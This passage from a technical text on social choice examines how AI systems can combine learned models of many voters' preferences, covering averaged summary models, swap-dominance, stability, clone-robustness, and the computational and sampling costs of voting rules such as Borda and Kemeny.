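In their model, voter i's utility for option x follows a normal distribution with mean βᵢ·x and variance ½. The average of N independent utilities of this kind is also normal, with variance 1/(2N) and mean β̄·x, where β̄ is the average of the voters' weights. The researchers measured the fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. For a summary model with weights β, the divergence from the average utility is

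a constant + (β̄·x − β·x)².

Setting β = β̄ makes the squared term zero for every x. The average weights are therefore best for every option, and the system can compute them before the options are known.

This result justifies averaging to approximate the average utility, but it does not show that the predicted profile is close to the voters' actual profile. In the donation example, the summary model's difference of −0.2 implies that Φ(0.2), or 58%, of voters prefer y, although 60% usually prefer x. Applying a voting rule to the summary model does not correct this, because y swap-dominates x in that model, so every common rule accepts y as a winner. Averaging can also erase a disagreement. If half of the voters have weights β and the other half −β, the summary model is the same as for a population that is indifferent between all options.

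Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing the summary model's choice with the Borda winner from the separate models. In simulations with five options and voters whose true weights were known, the two choices matched more often as the number of voters grew, reaching 93.9% of cases. On 3,000 test cases using the models of Moral Machine users, they matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

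The simulation was a mild test because the researchers drew the voters' weights from a normal distribution around a common mean, which makes the differences β·(x − y) symmetric around their average. In a large group like this, the majority and the average agree on every pair. A conflict like the one over the donation requires a lopsided distribution, in which a minority is further from zero than the majority. The Moral Machine figures are better evidence because the researchers did not choose how those users' preferences varied, although each user's model was learned from few answers.

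Evidence from other real data is mixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared a pooled Bradley-Terry model with the average of 98 individual models. The data were 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With two features, the two sets of weights differed in direction by only six or seven degrees, so the two designs would seldom lead to different decisions.

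Shirali and colleagues found a survey question on which the Borda count and the average clearly disagree. It asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as options and estimated their value to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. The average put the Republicans' favourite, "not at all likely", first. The researchers selected this question from many, so it shows that the two methods can disagree on real data, but not how often they do.

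### Consistency and strength of feeling

The model infers the large weights that dominate an average from how consistently people answer, and these weights do not necessarily reflect strong feelings. Because the noise has the same variance for everyone, the model can represent a person who nearly always gives the same answer only by making their weights large. In the donation example, y wins with 40% support because its supporters choose it 98% of the time, while the others choose x only 84% of the time. Y's supporters may care more about the donation, or they may answer more carefully.

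The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, separates these explanations. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total for one reaches a threshold b. If v is the difference in utility, the person chooses the preferred option with probability σ(2bv). Echenique and colleagues observe that the choices therefore depend only on the product of b and v. A person with v = 1 and b = 1 and a person with v = ½ and b = 2 both choose their favourite 88% of the time. The first person's preference is twice as strong, but a model fitted to their choices gives both people the same weights because the second waits for more evidence.

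Under this model the second person takes four times as long to answer on average, so response times can supply the missing information. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference, even if each person makes only one choice and remains anonymous. However, their main result assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it does not cover a population in which some people are more careful than others.

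A designer could instead scale everyone's weights to the same length before averaging. If the two groups in the donation example have exactly opposite priorities, this makes x win by 60 to 40. But scaling would also remove any real differences in how much people care.

Averaging also requires a record of which answers came from the same person. Suppose a system has only the pooled result that 51.4% of answers favour x. This fits the population in the example, whose average difference is −0.2, and a population in which every voter has a difference of 0.035 equally well. Option y has the higher average value in the first population and x in the second, and more anonymous answers would not distinguish them. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. prove general versions of this claim.

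Even a second answer from each person helps. If the system asks every voter about x and y twice, and the noise is independent each time, people in the divided population repeat their answer 82% of the time, compared with 50% in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to bring direct preference optimisation closer to the average, but the correction is only approximate. Many datasets contain few answers per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a collection of 240,000 votes on language models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

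### Keeping the models separate

A runtime vote needs only a ranking from each model. If each model's most probable ranking is used as the ballot, doubling a voter's weights changes nothing, so careful people have no more influence than careless ones, and a badly estimated length for the weight vector does no harm. The designer can also switch from the Borda count to Copeland's rule without refitting the models. But the system ignores any information in the weights about how strongly people feel, and it has to store and run every model.

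The vote can also use the models' probabilities instead of definite rankings. In their tests, Noothigattu and colleagues judged the summary model against a profile that averaged the voters' probabilities for each ranking. In the donation example, x then receives 51.4% of the vote instead of 60%, the same share as when the system pools the answers. Consistency matters again, because a voter who wavers contributes part of a vote to each side. The Borda theorem extends this match to longer lists. If the individual models are exact, a Borda count of their probabilities gives the same ranking as an unconstrained Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled answers about the same options.

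Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a compromise between one summary model and millions of separate ones. A small number of models would each represent a share of the population. Two models would be enough for the donation example, and a vote weighted by the size of the two groups would choose x. The researchers left open how to find such a set of models and how to combine them quickly.

### Learning the rule itself

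A designer can also train a neural network to combine preferences. The network takes a profile or a set of scores as input and produces a decision, and training adjusts it until its decisions are close to some target. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work on such networks. Some networks imitate existing rules that are slow to compute, such as Kemeny's. Others learn new rules that maximise total welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off voter, in simulated populations.

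Networks trained to imitate a voting rule have proved less reliable than their accuracy suggests. An and Du describe experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which such networks predicted a rule's winners well but often violated the principles that define the rule, especially on profiles unlike the training data. Training the networks directly on the principles worked better and produced rules unlike any named rule. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) applies the same idea to committee elections. A network trained to satisfy a full list of principles violated them less often, on average, than any existing rule in the comparison, but one trained on a shorter list did worse than the Borda count.

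This training cannot determine what a good decision is, because the designer has to choose the target first. A network trained to maximise average utility will give the donation to y, and one trained to follow the majority will give it to x, though both may reach their targets perfectly. *Differential Voting* (2026) likewise calls the choice of loss function, the formula that penalises errors during training, "a normative design decision". It proposes loss functions that correspond to particular voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule openly.

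The choice of where to combine preferences can be hard to notice. In the system described in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), ten language models each score a response on one criterion, such as truthfulness or clarity, and a small network combines the scores. The researchers trained the network on ratings from 14 simulated people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and picked one of them at random for each response. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 49.8% for a simple average of the ten scores. When the researchers instead used the average rating of all 14 people as the target, the network explained 69.0%.

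The second network's target is easier to predict because it contains less noise, so the rise does not mean that this network combined preferences better. Both networks minimised squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error for a randomly chosen person is the average over everyone. The same network would therefore be ideal for both targets. The researchers had already settled on an equally weighted average by using squared error and picking the simulated people with equal probability. Minimising absolute error would have led to the median instead. In the donation example, the average difference is −0.2 and the median is 1, so switching to absolute error would send the food to x instead of y.

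## When common voting rules agree, and when the set of options changes the winner

For the 21 voters choosing between four organisations, plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule each picked a different winner. A designer who holds a vote among models of the voters therefore has to justify the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that when a single summary model replaces the individual ones, the same option wins under nearly every familiar rule. Their proof uses a relation between options that they call swap-dominance.

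### Swap-dominance

Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Three options have six possible rankings, so there are three such comparisons to make. Noothigattu and colleagues give this profile as an example:

| Ranking with a above b | Share of voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Share of voters |
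|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35% | b, a, c | 35% |
| a, c, b | 10% | b, c, a | 10% |
| c, a, b | 10% | c, b, a | 0% |

In every row, the left share is at least as large as the right share, so a swap-dominates b. The left share is strictly larger in the last row, so b does not swap-dominate a. The same check shows that a and b both swap-dominate c.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition, and most pairs of options in a real election don't meet it. If a swap-dominates b, at least as many voters prefer a to b as the other way round (here 55% do), and a has at least as many first places as b, at least as many places in the top two, and so on down the ranking. Among the 21 voters, B swap-dominates D because everyone prefers B to D. No other pair meets the condition, so voting rules can disagree about A, B and C.

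### Why the rules agree on a summary model

The theorem covers voting rules with three properties:

- **Anonymity:** only the share of voters with each ranking matters, and not who they are.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all options alike, so exchanging two options throughout the profile exchanges them in the result.
- **Monotonicity:** moving a winning option up in some rankings never makes it lose, and never turns a losing option into a winner.

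Plurality, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and many others have all three properties, provided that they report every tied winner instead of breaking ties. If a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model generates the whole profile, the option with the highest average utility is among the winners under every rule with these properties. A system with a summary model can therefore choose that option without holding a vote.

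The first step of the proof shows that these rules respect swap-dominance, which means that if a swap-dominates b and b wins, a wins too. For example, suppose a rule elected b but not a in the table's profile. Now let the 10% of voters who rank c, a, b change their ranking to c, b, a. Then a still loses, because if it won, moving it back up would have to leave it a winner in the original profile. But the new profile is the old one with a and b exchanged. Since b won before, neutrality requires a to win now, which is a contradiction.

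The general proof applies the same change to each row's surplus, which is the share on the left minus the share on the right. If other options are between a and b, the change takes two moves. The first moves b up to just below a. By monotonicity, b is still a winner and a is still a loser after this move. The second moves a down to b's old place.

The other step shows that a higher average utility leads to swap-dominance. Let μ(a) and μ(b) be the average utilities of a and b, with μ(a) greater than μ(b), and take any two totals u₁ > u₂. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model with variance ½, we can compare the probability density of a drawing u₁ and b drawing u₂ with the density of the opposite case. The first divided by the second is

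exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(μ(a) − μ(b))),

which is greater than 1. Every draw of totals that ranks a above b has a counterpart in which a and b exchange totals and every other option keeps its own. The counterpart produces the same ranking with a and b exchanged, and it is less likely. Adding up all the draws shows that each ranking with a above b is more common than its exchanged version.

The Plackett-Luce formula for a ranking's probability gives the same result. Suppose the exponentials of the scaled average values are 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. The ranking a, b, c then has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or 33%, while b, a, c has probability 2/6 × 3/4, or 25%. The numerators multiply to the same number, but ranking the more valuable option first leaves a smaller denominator for second place.

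The option with the highest average utility therefore swap-dominates all the others. Any rule must elect at least one option, and whichever it elects, the option with the highest average utility must also win.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the result to more kinds of noise, including Poisson and gamma distributions, and to more rules, including Nanson's rule, which repeatedly deletes the options with below-average Borda scores. The original theorem does not cover Nanson's rule because the rule is not monotonic.

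Swap-dominance combines two weaker relations between options a and b. In the first, a majority prefers a to b. In the second, for every k, at least as many voters rank a in their top k as rank b there. These relations can conflict even when the majority preferences form a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, 4 of 11 voters rank a, b, c, 2 rank b, a, c, 3 rank b, c, a, and 2 rank c, a, b. Option a beats both others by 6 to 5, so Copeland's rule elects it. Option b has more first places (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8), and wins the Borda count by 14 to 12. No single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model could produce this profile, because in those models the two relations always agree.

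### What the agreement leaves out

Real populations can easily produce such profiles. The theorem does not apply to them, because it covers only the profile that a summary model predicts. That model averages away the voters' conflicts before a voting rule is applied.

Suppose that half of the voters rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a. The first group values the options at 10, 0 and −10, and the second values them at −10, 0 and 10. All three averages are zero, so the summary model rates the options equally and predicts that a third of voters will put b first, though almost nobody does. Plurality would eliminate b if it counted the voters' own rankings, but it ties b with a and c on the summary model's profile.

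With a small change to the example, all the rules choose a different winner from the summary model than from the voters' own rankings. If both camps value b at 5 instead of 0, their rankings stay the same. If the first camp also has 51% of the voters, the averages are 0.2 for a, 5 for b and −0.2 for c, so every rule in the theorem accepts b as a winner on the summary model's profile. On the voters' own rankings, plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all elect a. Option b may well be the better choice because nobody dislikes it, but that argument depends on how strongly people feel, and the agreement between the rules doesn't strengthen it.

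Using a few summary models, one for each camp, would preserve the conflict between camps. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to such a mixture, so the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### How often the summary changes the decision

In the Moral Machine test, the summary's choice matched the Borda winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so using the summary changed about one decision in 56 and one in 20, respectively.

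Computing the profile of 1.3 million models exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated it. They repeatedly drew a random voter and a ranking from that voter's model, then counted the Borda points. Some of the mismatches may therefore be near-ties that came out differently because of sampling error. In the simulations, the match rose from 93.9% to 96.2% with three options instead of five, and to 94.7% with 20 features instead of 10.

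The 98.2% figure applies to all the common rules, since with two options they all reduce to a majority vote, but the 95.1% figure applies only to the Borda count. The summary model gives the same winner under every rule. The rules may pick different winners from the voters' profile, however, and whenever they do, the summary model's winner must differ from at least one of them. A designer who prefers Copeland's rule or plurality would need to repeat the test with that rule.

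Both figures measure only the loss from summarising, and any errors in the fitted models come on top.

### When a losing option changes the winner

The food charity faces a different list of organisations with each donation. If its system chooses one organisation and another turns out to be closed, the staff would expect the choice to stand. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property stability. When some options are removed from a list but at least one of the original winners remains, a stable rule picks exactly the original winners that remain.

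The Borda count is not stable in general. In the paper's counterexample, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half gives these points:

| Options on the list | x | y | u | w | v | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | x |
| Only w, x and y | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | – | 0 + 1 = 1 | – | y |

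Neither voter has changed their ranking of x and y, and neither u nor v would have won. But both voters rank x above u and v, so x loses four points when those two options are removed, while y loses only two because just one voter ranks it above them. Copeland's rule also changes its winner from x to y on the same profile. Among the five options, x beats u and v and ties with the others, while y beats only w. Without u and v, x beats nothing and y wins.

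When options are ranked by a single summary score, removing other options cannot make the winner lose. The score β̄·x depends only on an option's own features and the average weights, so if x has the highest score on a long list, it also has the highest score on any shorter list that includes it. The Borda count and Copeland's rule are stable in the same way when applied to the profile of a Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, because on such a profile they elect only the options with the highest average utility.

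Swap-dominance alone does not guarantee stability. In the profile used to introduce it, a swap-dominates b and both swap-dominate c, but a and b tie under plurality with 45% of first places each. If c is removed, the 10% of voters who ranked it first move to a, which wins by 55% to 45%. A Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model avoids such ties because, when one option has a higher average utility than another, every ranking that places it above the other is strictly more common than the same ranking with the two exchanged.

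Stability is closely related to Arrow's Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, which no acceptable rule satisfies on all profiles of rankings. Averaging avoids that obstacle by using the size of each person's weights, which rankings leave out. It therefore depends on those sizes being meaningful, but they partly reflect how consistently people answer. The food charity's system combines the rankings from separate models by Borda count, so it does not depend on weight sizes in the same way, but it is not guaranteed to be stable.

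### Near-duplicate options

In the counterexample for the Borda count, every voter ranks x, u and v next to one another. Social choice theorists call such options clones. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding or removing a clone should not affect which other options can win, and that if a winning option is removed, one of its clones should win instead.

Clones can help or hurt an option, depending on the rule. Suppose 60% of voters prefer organisation x to organisation y, and x then registers a second branch next door. If x's supporters split evenly between the branches, plurality gives each branch 30% and y wins with 40%. Under the Borda count, clones that voters rank just below an option give it extra points, as u and v do for x. An organisation could exploit this by registering slightly less attractive branches.

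Whether two similar organisations are clones in a virtual democracy depends on how the system fills in the ballots. If it uses each model's most probable ranking, organisations with nearly the same features have nearly the same value and usually end up side by side. If it uses the probabilities from a random utility model, independent noise separates even identical options. In a Plackett-Luce model with two equally valuable options, each gets half of the first places. Adding an exact copy of one gives each of the three a third, so the duplicated option and its copy together get two-thirds, up from the half that the option had alone.

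Schulze's rule, instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs are three well-known rules that are independent of exact clones. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes until one remains. Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would create a cycle with those already kept.

Real options are seldom exact clones, because a few voters will usually rank something between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, examined what happens then, and proved that no rule that follows the majority between two options can keep the full guarantee. The proof adds a single voter to two opposed camps. Let 1,000 voters rank a, b, c, another 1,000 rank c, b, a, and one voter rank a, c, b. Everyone ranks b next to c, and all but one of the 2,001 voters rank a next to b.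 Whichever option wins, removing it leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, its near-clone b should win once a has gone, but c beats b by 1,001 to 1,000.
- If b wins, its clone c should win once b has gone, but a beats c by 1,001 to 1,000.
- If c wins, its clone b should win once c has gone, but a beats b by 1,001 to 1,000.

This requirement may be too strict, since a and b are at opposite ends of the last voter's ranking. Delemazure therefore also considers a weaker version, which requires that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing whether one of the pair wins or which other options win. With three options and a single winner, Schulze's rule and Ranked Pairs always satisfy the weaker version, and instant-runoff voting satisfies it as long as no more than a third of voters separate the pair. With four or more options, all three rules can fail it no matter how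 few voters separate the pair.

One of the counterexamples for instant-runoff voting has 405 voters, of whom 401 rank a and b side by side:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

With all four options present, the rule eliminates d, then c, then b, and a wins. But a wins only because b is also on the list. If either one is removed, the rule eliminates c first, c's 101 votes pass to d, and d beats the remaining near-clone by 203 to 202.

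Delemazure removed options from existing sets of rankings and found that such failures are less common in real data. One set came from 2,581 groups of five people. Each group ranked four statements that a language model had written from its members' opinions. Another set came from 1,070 local elections in Scotland. The table shows how often the rules met the strict requirement. Near-clones are pairs of options that some voters separate, but no more than 20% do.

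| Rule | Exact clones, deliberation groups | Near-clones, deliberation groups | Near-clones, Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The rules that withstand exact clones also did better with near-clones, although the theorem does not guarantee this. The need for such rules depends on where the options come from. None of the Scottish elections had exact clones, and nearly all of the near-clones were candidates from the same party. But 36.5% of the deliberation groups had at least one pair of exact clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings of the same size. Anyone building a system that votes on machine-written proposals should therefore expect duplicates.

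Choosing at random does not remove the problem. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that, on average, voters do not prefer the outcome of any other lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones do not affect the lottery, but approximate clones can change it, no matter how close they are to exact.

If a summary model's weights are already fixed, a duplicate of a losing option gets the same score and also loses, and a duplicate of the winner ties with it. A near-duplicate of the winner may narrowly beat it, but the outcome is then almost the same.

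### Duplicates in the training data

Duplicates can still affect a model through the comparisons that train it. A pooled Bradley-Terry model that can give each option any value ranks options by Borda score, and that score depends on which options are compared. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that adding an option close enough to an existing one should give the two almost the same value and leave all other values almost unchanged. They prove that the standard fit fails this test even with enough data to know every pairwise share exactly.

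To illustrate the failure, the researchers had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of people, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the simulated preferences gave romance the highest average value. After the researchers added near-duplicates of some descriptions and retrained the model, art came first. They built the example to show that duplicates can change the result, not to measure how often this happens with real training data.

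Their remedy is to make similar options share their influence. Each option's weight is the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. If the space is a square and the options are at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside one of the corners with weight 0.375 gives that pair weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two weights fall slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both options. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method passes their test if people's values change smoothly across the space. In the Paris experiment, adding the duplicates left the average values of the three topics roughly the same.

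The method turns the Borda count into a weighted one, which can fix the counterexample with five options. Suppose x, u and v are similar enough to share the weight of one option, so that each has weight ⅓, while y and w each have weight 1. Every voter ranks x above u and v, which gives x ⅓ + ⅓, and half of the voters rank it above y and w, which adds ½ + ½. Each option also gets half of its own weight for the comparison with itself, so x scores 1.83 in total. Option y gets ½ from x, u and v together, 1 from w and ½ from itself, so it scores 2 and wins. If u and v are removed, y still wins, by 2 to 1.5.

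*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) develops a general theory of such weights, which must be symmetric, change continuously, and make similar items share their importance. The theory also applies to the questions in a political survey, where asking about one issue several times would otherwise give it too much influence.

All these methods need a measure of distance between options. Halpern and colleagues point out that the designer now has to decide when two options are close, instead of detecting duplicates. For organisations with a few numerical features, this means deciding how many kilometres count the same as a week without a donation. This is harder for written proposals, because weights based on a standard embedding could treat two opposing proposals with similar wording as near-duplicates and reduce the influence of both.

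## What a decision costs to compute

Noothigattu and colleagues argued that a car needs a summary model because it has no time to run millions of separate ones. To check this argument, we need to separate the computing time for predicting each voter's preferences from the computing time for applying a voting rule to the predictions.

### Predicting with linear models

A linear model needs one multiplication per feature to value an option, so with N voters, m options and d features, predicting takes N·m·d multiplications. For the 1.3 million Moral Machine voters, ten options and 23 features, that is about 300 million. Even in 2018, a single processor core could perform several billion multiplications per second, so it would need about a tenth of a second or less. The weights fill about 120 megabytes at four bytes each. The food charity's task, with 30 voters, 238 organisations and seven features,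 takes about 50,000 multiplications.

The slow part of the 2018 system was computing the profile, which needs a probability for every possible ranking. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and 238 organisations have so many that the number is 464 digits long. Noothigattu and colleagues thought even estimating the profile by sampling took too much computation for real-time use.

The Borda count does not need the profile. Since an option gets a point for each option ranked below it, its expected points are the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the other options. This holds even though the comparisons are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the expected points that voter i gives to option x are

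the sum, over all other options y, of Φ(βᵢ·(x − y)).

For example, suppose a voter's average values for a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0. Option a beats b with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and c with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, so its expected score is 1.53 points. The expected scores of b and c are 1.00 and 0.47. This calculation doesn't require the probabilities of the six rankings.

Ten options form 45 pairs, so 1.3 million voters require about 59 million values of Φ. One processor core can compute these in roughly a second, and several cores can do it faster. This gives the exact Borda winner, which the researchers estimated by sampling. If the system instead uses each model's most probable ranking as the ballot, it only has to sort ten numbers per voter.

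A summary model still takes far less computation, at 230 multiplications per decision. But with linear models that reduction is seldom necessary, and the summary changed about one decision in 20 when there were ten options. A manufacturer might prefer the summary anyway, because it avoids storing 1.3 million people's moral preferences in every car.

### Counting the votes

Averaging the pairwise probabilities over the voters produces a table with one entry for each ordered pair of options. The Borda count adds up each row of this table, and Copeland's rule counts the entries above one half. With m options, both take about m² steps. Schulze's rule takes about m³ steps, or 13 million for 238 organisations, which is still fast. Plurality needs each option's probability of coming first, which the table does not contain. The Plackett-Luce model has a formula for this probability, while the Thurstone-Mosteller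 model requires a numerical integral for each option.

Kemeny's rule also uses only the pairwise table, but it can be much harder to compute. For each pair that a collective ranking orders against the majority, the rule adds a penalty equal to the majority's margin, and it selects the ranking with the lowest total penalty. If the majorities form a ranking, that ranking has no penalty and wins, as C, B, D, A does for the 21 voters. If the majorities form cycles, the rule has to overrule some of them, and the number of ways to do so grows very quickly with the number of options.

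Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only three voters, as Peters (2026) proved in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking is a solution. It matches both voters on every pair where they agree, and on every other pair any ranking disagrees with exactly one of them. Dwork and colleagues proved hardness for four voters in 2001, and *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) proved it for seven, but the case of three remained open for 25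 years. The language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the main construction in July 2026. Peters simplified it with the help of language models and checked it in Lean, a computer proof checker.

The proof shows that a fast method for Kemeny's rule would also solve Max Cut, an NP-hard problem about networks. The task in Max Cut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The proof translates a network into an election:

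- Each point becomes six blocks of options whose majorities form cycles. Of the 720 ways to order the blocks, exactly two have the lowest cost. One stands for putting the point in the left group and the other for putting it in the right group.
- Each link becomes two more options. One is cheaper to place if at least one end of the link is in the left group, and the other if at least one end is in the right group.

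Both savings are possible only when the link runs between the groups, so the cheapest ranking reveals the best division of the network.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of options grows. With ten options, a program can quickly find the best ranking by building it up from subsets. The best order for the options at the top does not depend on the order of those below, so the program needs to solve each of the 1,024 subsets only once. The 238 organisations have about 4 × 10⁷¹ subsets, which is too many for this method. The charity could still use Kemeny's rule when the majorities contained few cycles, but it could not count on an exact answer for every donation.

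### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P and NP, two standard classes of problems, are different, which is still an open question. To estimate how slow an algorithm must be, researchers have often made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

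OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time as roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. This exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, but the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule does not depend on the hypothesis.

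Many of those lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) bases them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. The hypothesis is compatible with the new algorithm but would rule out, for example, one that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps. If the hypothesis is true, a bound that used to exclude running times well below 2^n still excludes 2^(n^c) for every c below 1.

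The refutation has no practical use for elections either, because the new method is faster than older ones only on inputs far too large to write down. For Max-3-SAT, a related problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers this crossover point from about 2^68364 conditions to about 2^1016.

### Consulting a sample of voters

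A system that cannot consult every model can consult a random sample. Divide each Borda score by m − 1, so that every voter gives each option between 0 and 1. If the system draws K voters at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an option's average score in the sample is off by ε or more:

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Kε²).

The chance that any of the m options has such an error is at most m times as large. Setting 2m·e^(−2Kε²) equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for K gives

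K = ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

With ten options, a 1% chance of failure and ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 9,500 voters. It does not include population size, so the same sample is enough for a million voters or a billion. The number of options has little effect because it is inside the logarithm, and 238 options would need about 13,500 voters. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε quadruples the sample. For the Moral Machine models, consulting 9,500 voters reduces the 300 million multiplications to about 2.2 million.

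If the leading option is more than 2ε = 0.04 ahead in the sample, it is the true Borda winner unless the 1% failure has occurred. If the lead is smaller, the system can either consult everyone or accept the sample's choice, whose true score is at most 0.04 below the best. With ten options, that is about a third of a Borda point per voter. The error of a summary model cannot be controlled this way, because computing the model more precisely does not remove the error that comes from summarising.

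The system should draw a new sample for each decision. If it used the same 9,500 people every time, the other 1.29 million would never have any influence.

Other rules need different numbers of voters. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, assume that at least a share ε of all votes would have to change to change the winner (a minimum margin of victory). They prove that, up to a constant factor, the following sample sizes are enough to find the winner with probability 1 − δ.

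| Rule | Votes to sample |
|---|---|
| Plurality | ln(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda count | ln(m/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland's rule | (ln(m/δ))³/ε² |
| Instant-runoff voting | m²(m + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Any rule that uses only the share of voters with each ranking | (m!)² ln(m!/δ)/ε² |

The number of options does not affect how many votes plurality needs, because the shares of first places add up to 1 and only a few options can have large shares. Copeland's rule needs more votes because even a safe winner can depend on fairly close pairwise contests, whose results the sample must reproduce. For the Borda count, Bhattacharyya and Dey also prove that no method can use substantially fewer votes. The number given for instant-runoff voting may be much higher than necessary, since the minimum they prove for it does not grow with the number of options.

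The sample size in the last row covers Kemeny's rule, but for ten options it exceeds 10¹³ votes, more than any population could supply. Even with a smaller sample, the rule would be hard to compute, since it is already hard with three voters.

Constant factors matter in practice. For the Borda count, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives a sufficient sample size of 9·ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²). With m = 10 options, δ = 0.01 and a margin of victory of ε = 2%, that is about 85,500 voters. This is nine times the earlier figure because the formula replaces the earlier allowed error of ε with ε/3.

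These formulas also require the designer to know the margin in advance, which the check on the sample's lead does not. The problem is harder when voters belong to districts that each elect their own winner. For that case, *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) gives a method that works with an unknown margin, but only for two options.

### When every prediction is a call to a language model

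Predicting preferences with a language model takes far more computation than with a linear model. A language model with eight billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, while a linear model in the Moral Machine system computes an option's value with 23 multiplications.

Lequeu and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of online consultations, the largest of which had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals. Participants had voted on fewer than 900,000 of the roughly 238 million possible pairs of a person and a proposal. The researchers estimated that filling in the rest would take about 250 million calls to a language model, so they tested their eight-billion-parameter model only on three small consultations, none with more than 1,050 participants. If each prompt had 500 tokens and a graphics processor sustained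 400 trillion operations per second, the full job would take that processor about two months.

A single decision can also take a lot of computation, depending on how the system queries the model. For the food charity's 238 organisations and 30 voters, scoring each organisation separately would take 7,140 calls, and comparing every pair would take about 846,000. A sorting algorithm needs fewer than 2,000 comparisons per voter, or 60,000 in all, but it assumes that the model's predictions are consistent. If they form a cycle, the final ranking depends on which pairs the algorithm compared.

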